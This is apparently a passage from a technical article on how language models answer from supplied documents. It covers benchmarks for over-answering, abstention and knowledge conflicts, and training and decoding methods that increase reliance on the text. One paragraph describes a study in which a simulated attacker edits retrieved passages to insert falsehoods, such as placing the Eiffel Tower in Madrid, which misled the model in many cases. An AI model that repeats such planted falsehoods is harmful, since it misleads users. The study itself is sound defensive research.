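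An instruction can work well for the pump manual if the operator can say what a compliant answer looks like. A model told that the manual overrides general knowledge can answer that the valve closes anticlockwise. But suppose the manual lists three possible causes of a leaking seal, in no particular order, and the technician asks which to check first. The model will probably rank them by what it has learned about other pumps, even if every sentence of its explanation comes from the manual.

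## Answering from supplied documents

An operator can put the designated texts in a broad model's input with each question, rather than only telling the model what to ignore. The model still has what it learned in pretraining, so it has to detect when the pump manual lacks an answer and follow the manual when the two conflict.

### From a question to a grounded answer

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, describes a system for grounded answering that runs on a computer with 8 GB of memory. It searches a collection of 19,597 sentences from a fact-checking dataset, plus ten passages that Fasolino wrote. The system works in four steps:

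1. A small program turns the question and every passage into lists of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system picks the three passages whose lists are closest to the question's.
2. It puts these passages in the model's input, followed by the question.
3. An instruction tells the model to answer only from the passages, and to reply "Not enough information" if they don't contain the answer.
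4. The model answers or abstains.

For the first step, the system compares the question's list *q* with a passage's list *d*:

similarity = (*q* · *d*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here *q* · *d* means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |*q*| is the square root of *q* · *q*. If the lists had only two numbers, a question represented by (3, 4) would have a similarity of 0.96 to a passage represented by (4, 3) and 0 to one represented by (4, −3).

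The search returns three passages whether or not any of them is useful. One of Fasolino's questions is how many escalators the Burj Khalifa has, and the collection doesn't contain the answer. Only the instruction in the third step discourages the model from answering such a question from its weights.

Following that instruction can make a model less accurate. Fasolino's model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages, when prompted to use its own knowledge, but only 77.6% with the retrieved passages. For example, it had learned that the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied "Not enough information" when the search found no passage that said so. An operator who wants answers only from the supplied documents would consider that reply correct. These questions are about famous subjects. Supplying a manual should help much more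 with a question about a particular pump's pressure limit, which a model is unlikely to have learned in pretraining.

### When the text lacks the answer

The PFaithBench benchmark uses the paired contexts described in the first section. Zhang and colleagues built it because earlier tests mostly used different questions for texts with and without the answer, so a difference in scores could come from the questions. The benchmark has 3,344 pairs of contexts, and both contexts in a pair are used with the same question.

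One question is in what year Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient context is a paragraph on private schooling that includes the phrase "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient context is the same paragraph without the words "in Massachusetts in 1852". A language model made most alterations like this one, and two postgraduate students checked that the answers were gone. For another 1,000 questions, which require facts from more than one passage, Zhang and colleagues replaced a necessary passage with an irrelevant one.

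They told every model to answer only from the context, or to say "I don't know" if the context was insufficient. A separate model then sorted the responses into correct (C), wrong (W) and abstaining (IDK). If *y*⁺ is the response to the sufficient context and *y*⁻ the response to the insufficient one, the main measures are

over-answering = Pr(*y*⁻ is C or W)

over-abstention = Pr(*y*⁺ is IDK)

leakage = Pr(*y*⁻ is C)

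strict paired accuracy = Pr(*y*⁺ is C and *y*⁻ is IDK)

A model that always abstains never over-answers, and one that always answers never over-abstains, but both have a strict paired accuracy of zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested 27 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 12 of them both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, giving 39 sets of results. The table gives some of the averages.

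| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.2% | 9.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |

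Over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39 sets of results (the count in the paper's table; its text gives 35). Olmo-3-7B was the clearest exception. It rarely answered without evidence, but it declined nearly half of the questions that its context answered. The highest strict paired accuracy was 64.4%, so even the top-scoring model failed at least one item in more than a third of the pairs.

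Being good at finding answers in a text does not seem to help a model notice when an answer is missing. Llama-3.1-8B answered 65.3% of questions correctly from sufficient contexts and abstained on 51.3% of insufficient ones. If the two abilities were unrelated, it would pass both halves of a pair 33.5% of the time, and it did so 33.4% of the time. The same calculation comes within 2 points of the measured result for every other row of the table. An operator who has checked only that a model answers well from the manual still has to test it on questions the manual doesn't answer.

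Thinking raised the over-answering rate for ten of the 12 models and doubled it for Qwen3.6-27B. The rate fell for Qwen3.5-9B. The reason is unclear, since it rose for both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models in the same series. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with thinking on and off, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning, not between reasoning and none.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that post-training may cause over-answering in general, because it often rewards correct answers and treats abstention as a mistake. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Models with a thinking mode have presumably had a lot of this training, which would fit the results, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

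### How much over-answering comes from memory

Zhang and colleagues link over-answering to what they call internal knowledge leakage. Every model gave some correct answers without the necessary context, and in most families the larger models did so more often. The average rate was 14.7% for the Llama models and 5.8% for the two Olmo models. These correct answers made up 15% to 41% of all over-answers, depending on the family, and the rest did not match the reference answer.

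But a correct answer doesn't have to come from memory. Some questions that need several passages ask for a comparison, such as which of two films came out first, and a model can guess these correctly half the time. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on answerable examples, it answered nearly everything. With insufficient context, it was still right on 53% of questions that need several passages and 13% of questions about a single passage. Guesses and clues in the remaining passages probably explain part of that difference. Larger models may also be better at using such clues, so stored facts may not fully explain why leakage grows with model size.

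The measure can also miss knowledge that comes from memory. In one quarter of PFaithBench's pairs, the sufficient context contains a deliberately false statement, and the reference answer is false too. One such context gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. Without that sentence, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Spanish", which is true. Zhang and colleagues present this as a typical leak, but their formula counts it as a wrong answer because the reference is "Catalan". If this part of the benchmark adds almost nothing to measured leakage, the average for the other three parts is about a third higher than the published figure, which brings it to nearly 20% for the Llama models.

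It is also debatable whether "Spanish" was a fault. The insufficient context still included Cabello's birthplace, Havana, and the model reasoned that people in Cuba speak Spanish. Under NIST's rule, a reader may combine a text with background knowledge if that knowledge alone would not give the answer. A reader who has never heard of Cabello would need the text to answer. But a birthplace only makes a native language likely, so the text supports "probably Spanish" at most. Likewise, if the pump manual said only that the pump is sold in the United States, a model could infer that it runs on 120 volts. Some operators would welcome that inference, but a technician who relied on it could damage a pump built for 240 volts.

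### The same model with irrelevant passages

In one of Fasolino's tests, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B abstained in all 147 runs when given three true passages on unrelated subjects and the usual instruction to answer only from them. The same model over-answered 48.7% of the time on PFaithBench, although Fasolino used a version compressed to 4 bits per weight.

The 147 runs cover only 37 different questions, but chance still can't explain the gap. If the model over-answered even 8% of such questions, the probability of seeing no case in 37 would be only about 5%.

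The most likely explanation is that PFaithBench's contexts are near misses: they cover the right topic but lack the detail needed to answer. A paragraph about compulsory schooling looks like the right place to find a date for Massachusetts, and the model has to detect that the date is missing. That is much harder than recognizing that a passage is about something else. Real searches also return near misses, because they pick the passages most similar to the question. A technician who asks for the pump's maximum temperature will probably get the page on its maximum pressure.

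But the two tests also differ in other ways. PFaithBench's prompt, unlike Fasolino's, asks for step-by-step reasoning, which can lead the model to reason its way into an answer, as in the Cabello case. PFaithBench also uses a setting that makes the model's word choice more random.

The scoring may matter more. Fasolino's program counts any answer containing a phrase such as "not provided" or "unclear" as an abstention, before it checks for the correct answer. If a model replied that the passages don't give Kaepernick's team but that it was the 49ers, the program would count the reply as an abstention, while PFaithBench's judge would count it as an answer. Such mixed replies occurred in Fasolino's tests with altered passages, where 57.6% of the answers that repeated an inserted falsehood also contained one of the abstention phrases.

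The reply about Kaepernick is weak evidence against the near-miss explanation, because the model abstained even though the search had supplied the closest passages available. Those passages may still have been far from the subject, since the collection consists of short sentences on many topics. To separate these causes, a researcher could pair each PFaithBench question with an unrelated passage, keeping the prompt and scoring the same. Until then, an operator should assume that a model's perfect record with irrelevant text is a poor guide to how it will behave when the search finds almost the right page.

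### When the text contradicts the model

A model can also fail when the text does contain an answer, if that answer conflicts with what the model learned in training. Researchers have studied such knowledge conflicts for several years. Zhang and colleagues mention *ClashEval* (2024), which tested models on evidence that contradicted their internal knowledge. They also mention *FaithEval* (2025), which covers contexts that lack an answer, contradict one another or contradict the real world, such as "the moon is made of marshmallows", the example in its title.

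PFaithBench has 791 questions, each with a true context and an altered one, like the two versions of Cabello's biography. The table shows how often some of the models gave the answer stated in the context.

| Model | True context | Altered context |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 83.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.5% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking | 88.2% | 48.4% |
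| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 89.6% | 54.2% |

Abstention explains only a small part of the drop. With the altered contexts, Llama-3.1-70B abstained 18.6% of the time and gave a wrong answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% wrong answers with the true contexts. Many of the additional wrong answers are presumably the real-world answers, though the published categories don't separate these from other mistakes.

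These figures probably exaggerate how often a model would reject a clear statement in a manual. No model scored above 54.2% on the altered contexts, and size made little difference in some families. Qwen3-0.6B must know far fewer facts than Qwen3-32B, but in thinking mode they scored almost the same, at 48.4% and 48.2%. If stored knowledge were the only obstacle, the smaller model should have followed the altered texts more often.

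Some of the altered contexts may be ambiguous or contradict themselves. Cabello's altered biography still gives her birthplace as Havana, which makes "Catalan" an odd answer. Such problems would lower every model's score, so they can't explain why the Llama models did so much worse than Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages.

The conflict over the pump's valve is milder than many of these cases. A valve that closes anticlockwise is unusual, but it doesn't contradict any specific fact the model has learned about this pump. A model might accept the manual's statement more easily than a false statement about a famous singer. PFaithBench has no separate category for unusual but plausible statements, although operators of specialised assistants probably encounter these more often than plain falsehoods.

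### Whether a model should ever override a document

Following the document is not always best for the user. If a manual misprinted the maximum pressure as 60 bar instead of 6, a technician would be better off with a model that flagged the figure as doubtful.

Errors can also be deliberate. Fasolino simulated an attacker who edits passages after the search has found them, for instance by changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Madrid. When one of the three passages was altered, the model failed to answer correctly 35.7% of the questions it had got right from clean passages, and when all three were altered, the figure was 72.0%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model answered that the tower "is located in Madrid, Spain, not France".

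The results only partly support Fasolino's conclusion that supplied text replaces the model's own knowledge rather than competing with it. When all three passages were altered, the model abstained 62.9% of the time and repeated an inserted falsehood only 15.2% of the time. If the text had replaced what the model knew, the model should have repeated falsehoods more often, although some of the edits may not have affected the fact in question. The same model's low score on PFaithBench's altered contexts also suggests that its own knowledge still has some influence.

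Letting a model override a document is risky because the model cannot reliably distinguish errors from exceptions. Most valves close clockwise, so a correct instruction to close an unusual valve anticlockwise can look like a misprint. So can a law that changed last month, an unusual drug dose that a specialist clinic has good reasons to use, or the rules of a fictional world. In these cases the document is right for its purpose and the model's general knowledge is misleading.

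How much a model should trust a supplied text depends on where the text comes from. If the operator has checked a manual and controls who can edit it, the model should follow it. If the passages come from the open web, where anyone can publish a falsehood, more scepticism makes sense. The model can't determine the source from the passage alone, so the operator has to state it in the instruction.

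A middle course is for the model to give the document's answer and mention the conflict. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this with Cabello. Its reasoning included the point that Catalan was an unlikely language for someone from Cuba, but its final answer was only "Catalan". PFaithBench's judge would have accepted an added warning, because its instructions allow harmless extra explanation. An operator who wants such warnings has to make an exception to the rule against outside facts.

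### Grounding scores for closed models

PFaithBench covers only open-weight models. For the leading closed models, the most detailed evidence comes from FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) introduced with 1,719 examples. Each consists of a document, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as finance, medicine and law. In one example, the document describes how US appeals courts treat federal prosecutions over medical marijuana, and the model is asked what the First Circuit concluded.

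A response passes only if every claim that needs support has it, so an otherwise perfect summary of the pump manual would fail if it added that water boils at 100 °C. A vague or evasive response also fails, even if everything in it is supported. Otherwise a model could score well by saying very little, for example that a company "faced challenges" when a user asks why its revenue fell.

This makes the scores look low. If each claim in a response has a probability *p* of being supported, independently of the others, a response with *n* claims passes with a probability of

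*pⁿ*

With ten claims and a *p* of 97%, only 74% of responses pass.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for 15 closed models. It also gives their scores on FACTS Parametric, a set of difficult closed-book questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The table compares the two scores for some of the models.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book facts |
|---|---|---|
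| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Greater factual knowledge doesn't make a model better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book facts but 5 points lower on grounding, slightly more than the margins of error would explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro on grounding but less than half as high on closed-book facts. Newer models aren't always better grounded either, since GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

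In March 2026, a newsletter by Doroshenko listed GPT-5.2 as the leader on FACTS Grounding, with a score of 76.17%. That result predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is not a good guide to the best current performance.

### How reliable the judges are

The scores also depend on the models that grade the responses. The original version, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), averaged the verdicts of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The current version uses only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Models tend to favour their own writing, and averaging two judges reduces this bias without removing it. Both judges are also scored on the benchmark, and Anthropic's Claude models no longer have a judge from their own family.

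Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, 252 of which people considered grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of those, and GPT-5 accepted 73%. Judging from the published precision figures, Gemini also accepted about half of the 68 responses that people rejected, and GPT-5 about a third. A judge that called every response grounded would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5, but it would have missed every ungrounded response.

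If these error rates held for every model, a model whose responses people always accepted would score about 78%, and one whose responses they always rejected would score about 42%. GPT-5.2's 76.17% would then be close to the highest possible score. This 42–78% range can't be taken literally, because the error rates come from a small sample and the o3 model scored below 42%, perhaps partly because of evasive answers. But a score of 74% doesn't mean that people would find unsupported claims in 26% of a model's responses. Small differences between models also mean less than the published margins of error suggest, because those margins don't account for the judges' mistakes.

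### Summaries and refusals

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run another widely used leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise articles, and a detection program estimates how many of the summaries contain claims the article doesn't support. Vectara later found this test too easy and too coarse for current models. It describes a replacement with a larger, harder set of articles, meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

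The detection program also has weaknesses. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers propose FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of errors marked by people before it grades a response. They use it to test summaries, question answering and descriptions of data. The examples clarify what counts as an error, but they also make the scores reflect the annotators' views.

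FACTS and the summary test include no questions where the model should abstain, like the one about the boiling point of water. Every FACTS request has an answer in its document, and a model can always summarise an article from the article itself. This limits how useful the tests are to anyone who wants to confine a model to a manual, because a closed model could lead both leaderboards and still over-answer as often as the open-weight models did on PFaithBench.

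The two leaderboards also treat refusals differently. Vectara's hallucination rate covers only the articles that a model agreed to summarise, and a separate answer rate shows how many it summarised. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing the hardest articles, whereas on FACTS those refusals would count as failures.

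## Making a model rely on the supplied text

Researchers have tried to make broad models rely more on supplied text by changing how a program picks each token, how the network's layers work, and what the model learns in post-training. Most of these methods address knowledge conflicts, such as the valve that closes anticlockwise. They help much less with questions the text doesn't answer, such as the boiling point of water, and some could make over-answering worse.

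### Comparing scores with and without the passage

*Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, needs no training. For each new token, the program runs the model twice, once with the passage and once with only the question. Each run gives every possible token a raw score, or *logit*, and a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit. The program combines the two runs:

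adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × logit with the passage − *a* × logit without it

The setting *a* controls the strength of the adjustment, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The table applies the formula to the pump valve example with *a* = 0.5. The logits are invented, and the shares assume that only these two answers are possible.

| Answer | With the manual | Without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
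| Anticlockwise (manual) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| Clockwise (memory) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.3 |
| Share for "anticlockwise" | 45% | 12% | 67% |

The manual raised the score of "anticlockwise" by 2.0 and the score of "clockwise" by only 0.2. The formula increases this difference enough to change which answer is more likely.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on passages in which another name had replaced the correct answer. LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model without instruction tuning, gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. FLAN-T5 11B, which was instruction-tuned, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its score on unaltered passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

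Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found the same trade-off in six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding raised their average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradict what the model had learned and lowered it by 2.1 points on passages that agree with it. The loss occurs because the formula penalises any answer the model already knew. Suppose the right answer scores 4 with or without the passage, and a wrong word from the passage scores 3 with it and 0 without it. With *a* = 0.5, the formula gives the wrong word 4.5 and the right answer 4.

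The method can also fail on conflicts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested it on ConFiQA, a benchmark of documents with altered facts. On single-fact questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the document's exact answer 49.0% of the time with ordinary decoding but only 38.1% with context-aware decoding. Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 3.5 points on the same benchmark, but they scored partial matches and tuned the method's strength on a separate set of questions. An operator would have to tune it similarly on questions about the actual manual.

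Lee and colleagues also propose a version that does less damage. It compares the full prompt with two others. One keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge, and the other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from an unrelated question. If ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E are its log-probabilities under the two alternatives,

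score = ℓ + 1.0 × (ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5 × (ℓ − ℓ_E)

The first comparison gets more weight because changing the instruction matters mainly when the passage and the model's memory disagree. This version gained 7.2 points on conflicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but it requires three model runs per token.

### Why the formula does not produce abstention

If the manual doesn't mention boiling water, including it may hardly change the logits for that question. When a token has the same logit *L* with and without the manual, its adjusted score is (1 + *a*)*L* − *aL* = *L*. Shi and colleagues mention this property in a footnote about irrelevant contexts. The model therefore answers "100 °C" as readily as before, however high *a* is.

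The formula can strengthen abstention if an instruction has already made it more likely. Suppose the prompt with the manual includes an instruction to reply "not stated" when the answer is missing, and the prompt without the manual omits it. With the manual and the instruction, "100 °C" scores 3.0 and "not stated" scores 2.0. Without them, the scores are 3.2 and 0. With *a* = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2.9 and 3.0, and the share for "not stated" rises from 27% to 52%.

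Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with their own version, using passages that lack the answer and an instruction to reply "unknown". The share of "unknown" replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still failed to abstain half the time.

### Turning down the feed-forward layers

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. *Attention* carries information from one position in the input to another, so the manual can influence the answer only through attention. A *feed-forward network* then processes each position separately. Earlier research found that these networks hold many of the facts a model learned in training.

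The division between attention, which carries the supplied text, and the feed-forward networks, which carry memory, is only approximate. The feed-forward networks also process what attention brings in from the manual, so a model couldn't read without them. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a single fact is spread across many neurons and that different methods of locating it identify different neurons. Finding where a fact is stored also doesn't necessarily show where to intervene.

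SPARK therefore doesn't search for particular facts. It adds an adjustable gate to every feed-forward network:

gate = 2 × σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

new *h* = *h* + gate × feed-forward output

*h* is the list of numbers representing the current position, *w* and *b* are the values SPARK trains, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training starts with *w* and *b* at zero, so every gate is exactly 1 and the model is initially unchanged. A gate below 1 weakens the network's contribution, and a gate above 1 strengthens it. The gates add less than 0.01% to the number of trainable weights, and the original weights stay fixed. SPARK trains the gates with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used on LittleLearner, and rewards answers that match a reference and have the right format.

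| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | With SPARK | Qwen3-8B | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six question-answering sets (word overlap) | 56.0 | 67.0 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| ConFiQA, one fact, altered (exact match) | 5.7 | 10.8 | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| ConFiQA, chain of facts, one altered | 11.1 | 14.2 | 21.3 | 30.3 |
| ConFiQA, chain of facts, all altered | 7.8 | 10.0 | 18.5 | 21.1 |

The smaller model's large gain is partly due to format. Its average on three of the six question-answering sets rose from 59.9 to 69.1, but rewarding the format alone raised it to 65.2. Word-overlap scores favour short answers, so more than half of that gain may come from neater replies. The ConFiQA questions, which were not used in training, are better evidence of reliance on the text, though most of the gains on them are small.

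SPARK preserves general ability fairly well. The smaller model lost 1.2 points on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, compared with 5.1 points when Li and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights.

If the supplied text doesn't answer a question, such as what the boiling point of water is, SPARK could make the model more likely to answer from memory. That is the opposite of what an operator wants. Li and colleagues let the gates rise above 1 so that the model can draw more on memory when the retrieved evidence is insufficient or unreliable. A developer could limit the gates to 1, but would probably also have to add a reward for abstaining.

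### Detecting conflicts in a model's activations

*Latent probing* uses a small classifier, or probe, to read information from a model's activations. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* found that activations differ between statements that agree with what a model learned and statements that contradict it. The difference is clearest in the later layers, and irrelevant text makes it less clear.

The paper's system, ProbeRAG, uses this difference in three steps. GPT-4o first splits the passage into single facts, and a program keeps those most similar to the question. A probe then classifies each fact as agreeing or conflicting with the model's knowledge, and the program marks the conflicting ones. Finally, the model, which has been fine-tuned to pay more attention to marked text, answers the question. The extra attention helped in moderation, but accuracy fell when the fine-tuning gave it too much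 weight.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was 97.3% accurate on held-out data similar to its training data, and 82% to 88% accurate on three other benchmarks. The full system raised the model's exact-match score on ConFiQA's single-fact questions from 49.0% to 91.7%. However, part of ConFiQA was used for training, and the probe accounts for little of the gain, since the system scored 86.4% without it. The probe mattered more on FaithEval, the benchmark that includes the marshmallow moon example. The model scored 53.1% there with an ordinary prompt, 47.6% with ProbeRAG minus the probe, and 64.4% with the full system.

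Such a probe can't detect a missing answer, because a manual that doesn't mention boiling water doesn't contradict anything. The probe may also partly be detecting implausible statements, since it was trained on pairs of real and altered facts. A manufacturer could still use one to find the sentences in a manual that conflict with a model's expectations, such as the one about the valve, and then test the model on them.

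### Adding a document to the weights as well

*Parametric injection* turns each document into a small correction to the model's weights and adds the correction only when a question needs that document. The further training described earlier, by contrast, changes the model once for a whole collection.

In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested the method with LoRA corrections to the feed-forward networks. For each passage, the model writes one rewording and three questions with answers, which become the training text for that passage's correction. The test had 600 questions about 300 news articles from 2025, published after the models' training cutoffs. They supplied the right passages directly, so search errors could not affect the results.

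| Model | No passage | Correction only | Text only | Text and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.5% | 13.5% | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8% | 20.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

The corrections contain few of the passages' details, but they help the models use the text. Tang and colleagues think each correction stores the general meaning of its passage and guides the model to the relevant part. On ConFiQA, using corrections together with the text also made all three models follow the altered facts more often.

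Part of the benefit may come from practice at answering questions. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained one general correction on 400 examples from many passages and used it alongside the text on two tests of multi-step reasoning. The passage-specific corrections still did better in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, the general correction raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 28.3% to 47.3%, compared with 40.0% for the passage-specific ones.

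When every retrieved passage was irrelevant, models with only the corrections scored no worse than models with no passages. The score counts correct answers, so the models must have been answering from memory or guessing. Tang and colleagues consider this result a strength, but an operator who wants abstention would count those answers as leakage or over-answering.

Storage is another obstacle. Each correction for the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 6.7 MB. If a 20,000-word pump manual were split into 200 passages, its corrections would take about 1.3 GB, roughly 10,000 times as much as the text.

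### Preference training on altered documents

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, created the ConFiQA dataset and used it to train models to prefer the document's answer. They took facts about well-known subjects and had GPT-4 write a short description containing each one. A program then replaced the key name throughout. In one example, the altered text makes the footballer Bobby Moore American and Željko Komšić president of the United States. The question is who is head of state in Moore's country of citizenship. The faithful response follows from the document and gives Komšić, while the "stubborn" one follows from real facts and gives Charles III.

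The training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), uses both responses. If *f* and *s* are the probabilities that the model gives to the faithful and stubborn responses, and *f*₀ and *s*₀ are the starting model's probabilities for them,

loss = −ln σ(*β* × [ln(*f* ÷ *f*₀) − ln(*s* ÷ *s*₀)])

The loss falls as the faithful response gains probability relative to the stubborn one. The setting *β* controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The table shows how often models gave the document's answer to single-fact questions.

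| Model | Original | With a reworded prompt | Fine-tuned on faithful responses only | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

The reworded prompt presents the passage as someone's opinion and asks for the answer according to that person. For Qwen2-7B, the rewording alone produced about two-thirds of the gain, so it is worth trying before any training.

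Bi and colleagues conclude that a model must be trained on the stubborn response as well as the faithful one. The evidence for this is mixed, because ProbeRAG without its probe relied largely on ordinary fine-tuning and still did well on ConFiQA. Context-DPO also helps some models more than others. When *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* repeated the method, Llama-3.1-8B's exact matches rose from 49.0% to 76.7%, but Qwen3-8B's stayed at about 64%.

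The preference did carry over to another dataset. On altered passages from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 92.5% of the time, up from 54.8%. Without a document, the models' scores on a truthfulness test changed by at most 2.2 points, so they presumably kept their outside knowledge and learned only to answer from the document when the two conflicted.

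Context-DPO doesn't teach a model to abstain, because every document in its training data contains an answer. It could even make a model less likely to abstain. Llama-3.1-8B answered nearly every question after Zhang and colleagues trained it only on answerable examples, though they used a different training method.

### Paired training for answering and abstaining

Zhang and colleagues addressed missing answers directly by training models on paired contexts like those in PFaithBench. They used GRPO with these rewards:

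| Response | Context contains the answer | Context lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

The rule penalises leakage by scoring a correct answer from memory −1 when the context lacks it. But when the context contains the answer, the rule scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention. A manufacturer would probably want the reverse for a pressure limit. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that penalises wrong answers and abstentions equally in that case.

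A manufacturer might also want to penalise unsupported answers more heavily, for example with −5 instead of −1. In the usual version of GRPO, this would have no effect if only two rewards are possible, because the method rescales the rewards within each group of attempts and their size cancels out.

The mix of training examples has a much clearer effect. Models trained only on unanswerable contexts abstained so often that strict paired accuracy, which counts a pair only if both responses are right, fell to zero. Results were best when about half the training contexts were unanswerable. The table shows strict paired accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, including on two sets of ConFiQA contexts that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training.

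| Training data | Questions needing several passages | Questions needing one passage | ConFiQA, true contexts | ConFiQA, altered contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 30.0% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 19.1% |
| Paired contexts | 61.0% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 42.4% |
| Answerable: several passages; unanswerable: one | 27.4% | 31.5% | 61.4% | 24.8% |
| Answerable: one passage; unanswerable: several | 0.0% | 14.7% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

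Paired training roughly doubled the score on the first two sets. It also helped with altered contexts, although the training included no false statements.

The last two rows show what can go wrong without pairs. If every answerable example has several passages and every unanswerable one has a single passage, a model can abstain perfectly by recognising the type of example, without checking for the answer. The model in the third row often did this, answering 63.4% of the unanswerable questions that need several passages and declining 61.7% of the answerable ones that need a single passage. The model trained on the reversed data showed the opposite pattern, declining 95.6% of the answerable questions that need several passages.

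Models don't always learn this shortcut. On questions that need several passages, Qwen3-4B improved from 32.9% to between 45% and 48% even with unpaired data, but paired data raised its score to 60.5%. A manufacturer training a model on questions about the pump should therefore avoid taking all the unanswerable questions from a different source. It is better to take a question the manual answers and remove the relevant sentence from a copy of the page.

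### The effect on general ability

Zhang and colleagues report that this training leaves general ability intact, and most of their results support the claim. After paired training, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 76.9% to 77.8% on an instruction-following test and from 33.4% to 38.0% on a mathematics test. But Qwen3-4B fell from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It also scored 31% after training only on abstention, but 35.7% after training only on answers. The model may have become too willing to decline questions that come without a document, though the published scores don't show this directly.

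An older experiment found a much larger loss in performance. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on supplied text. The model became more faithful, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Shorter responses did not fully explain the drop, because scores also fell considerably among responses of similar length. The model, training method and test all differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the loss probably depends on how a developer carries out the training.

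### How ordinary instruction tuning can weaken reliance on text

Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what the user asks, but it can also make the model rely less on the user's documents. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that when the supplied text contradicts the model's knowledge, reliance on the text rises at first and then falls. The fall begins quite early in tuning, while scores on standard benchmarks are still rising, so a developer who keeps the version with the best benchmark scores could choose one that is worse at following a manual.

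A likely reason is that many tuning examples supply text that agrees with what the model has already learned. The model can then answer correctly from memory, so training does not favour reading the text.

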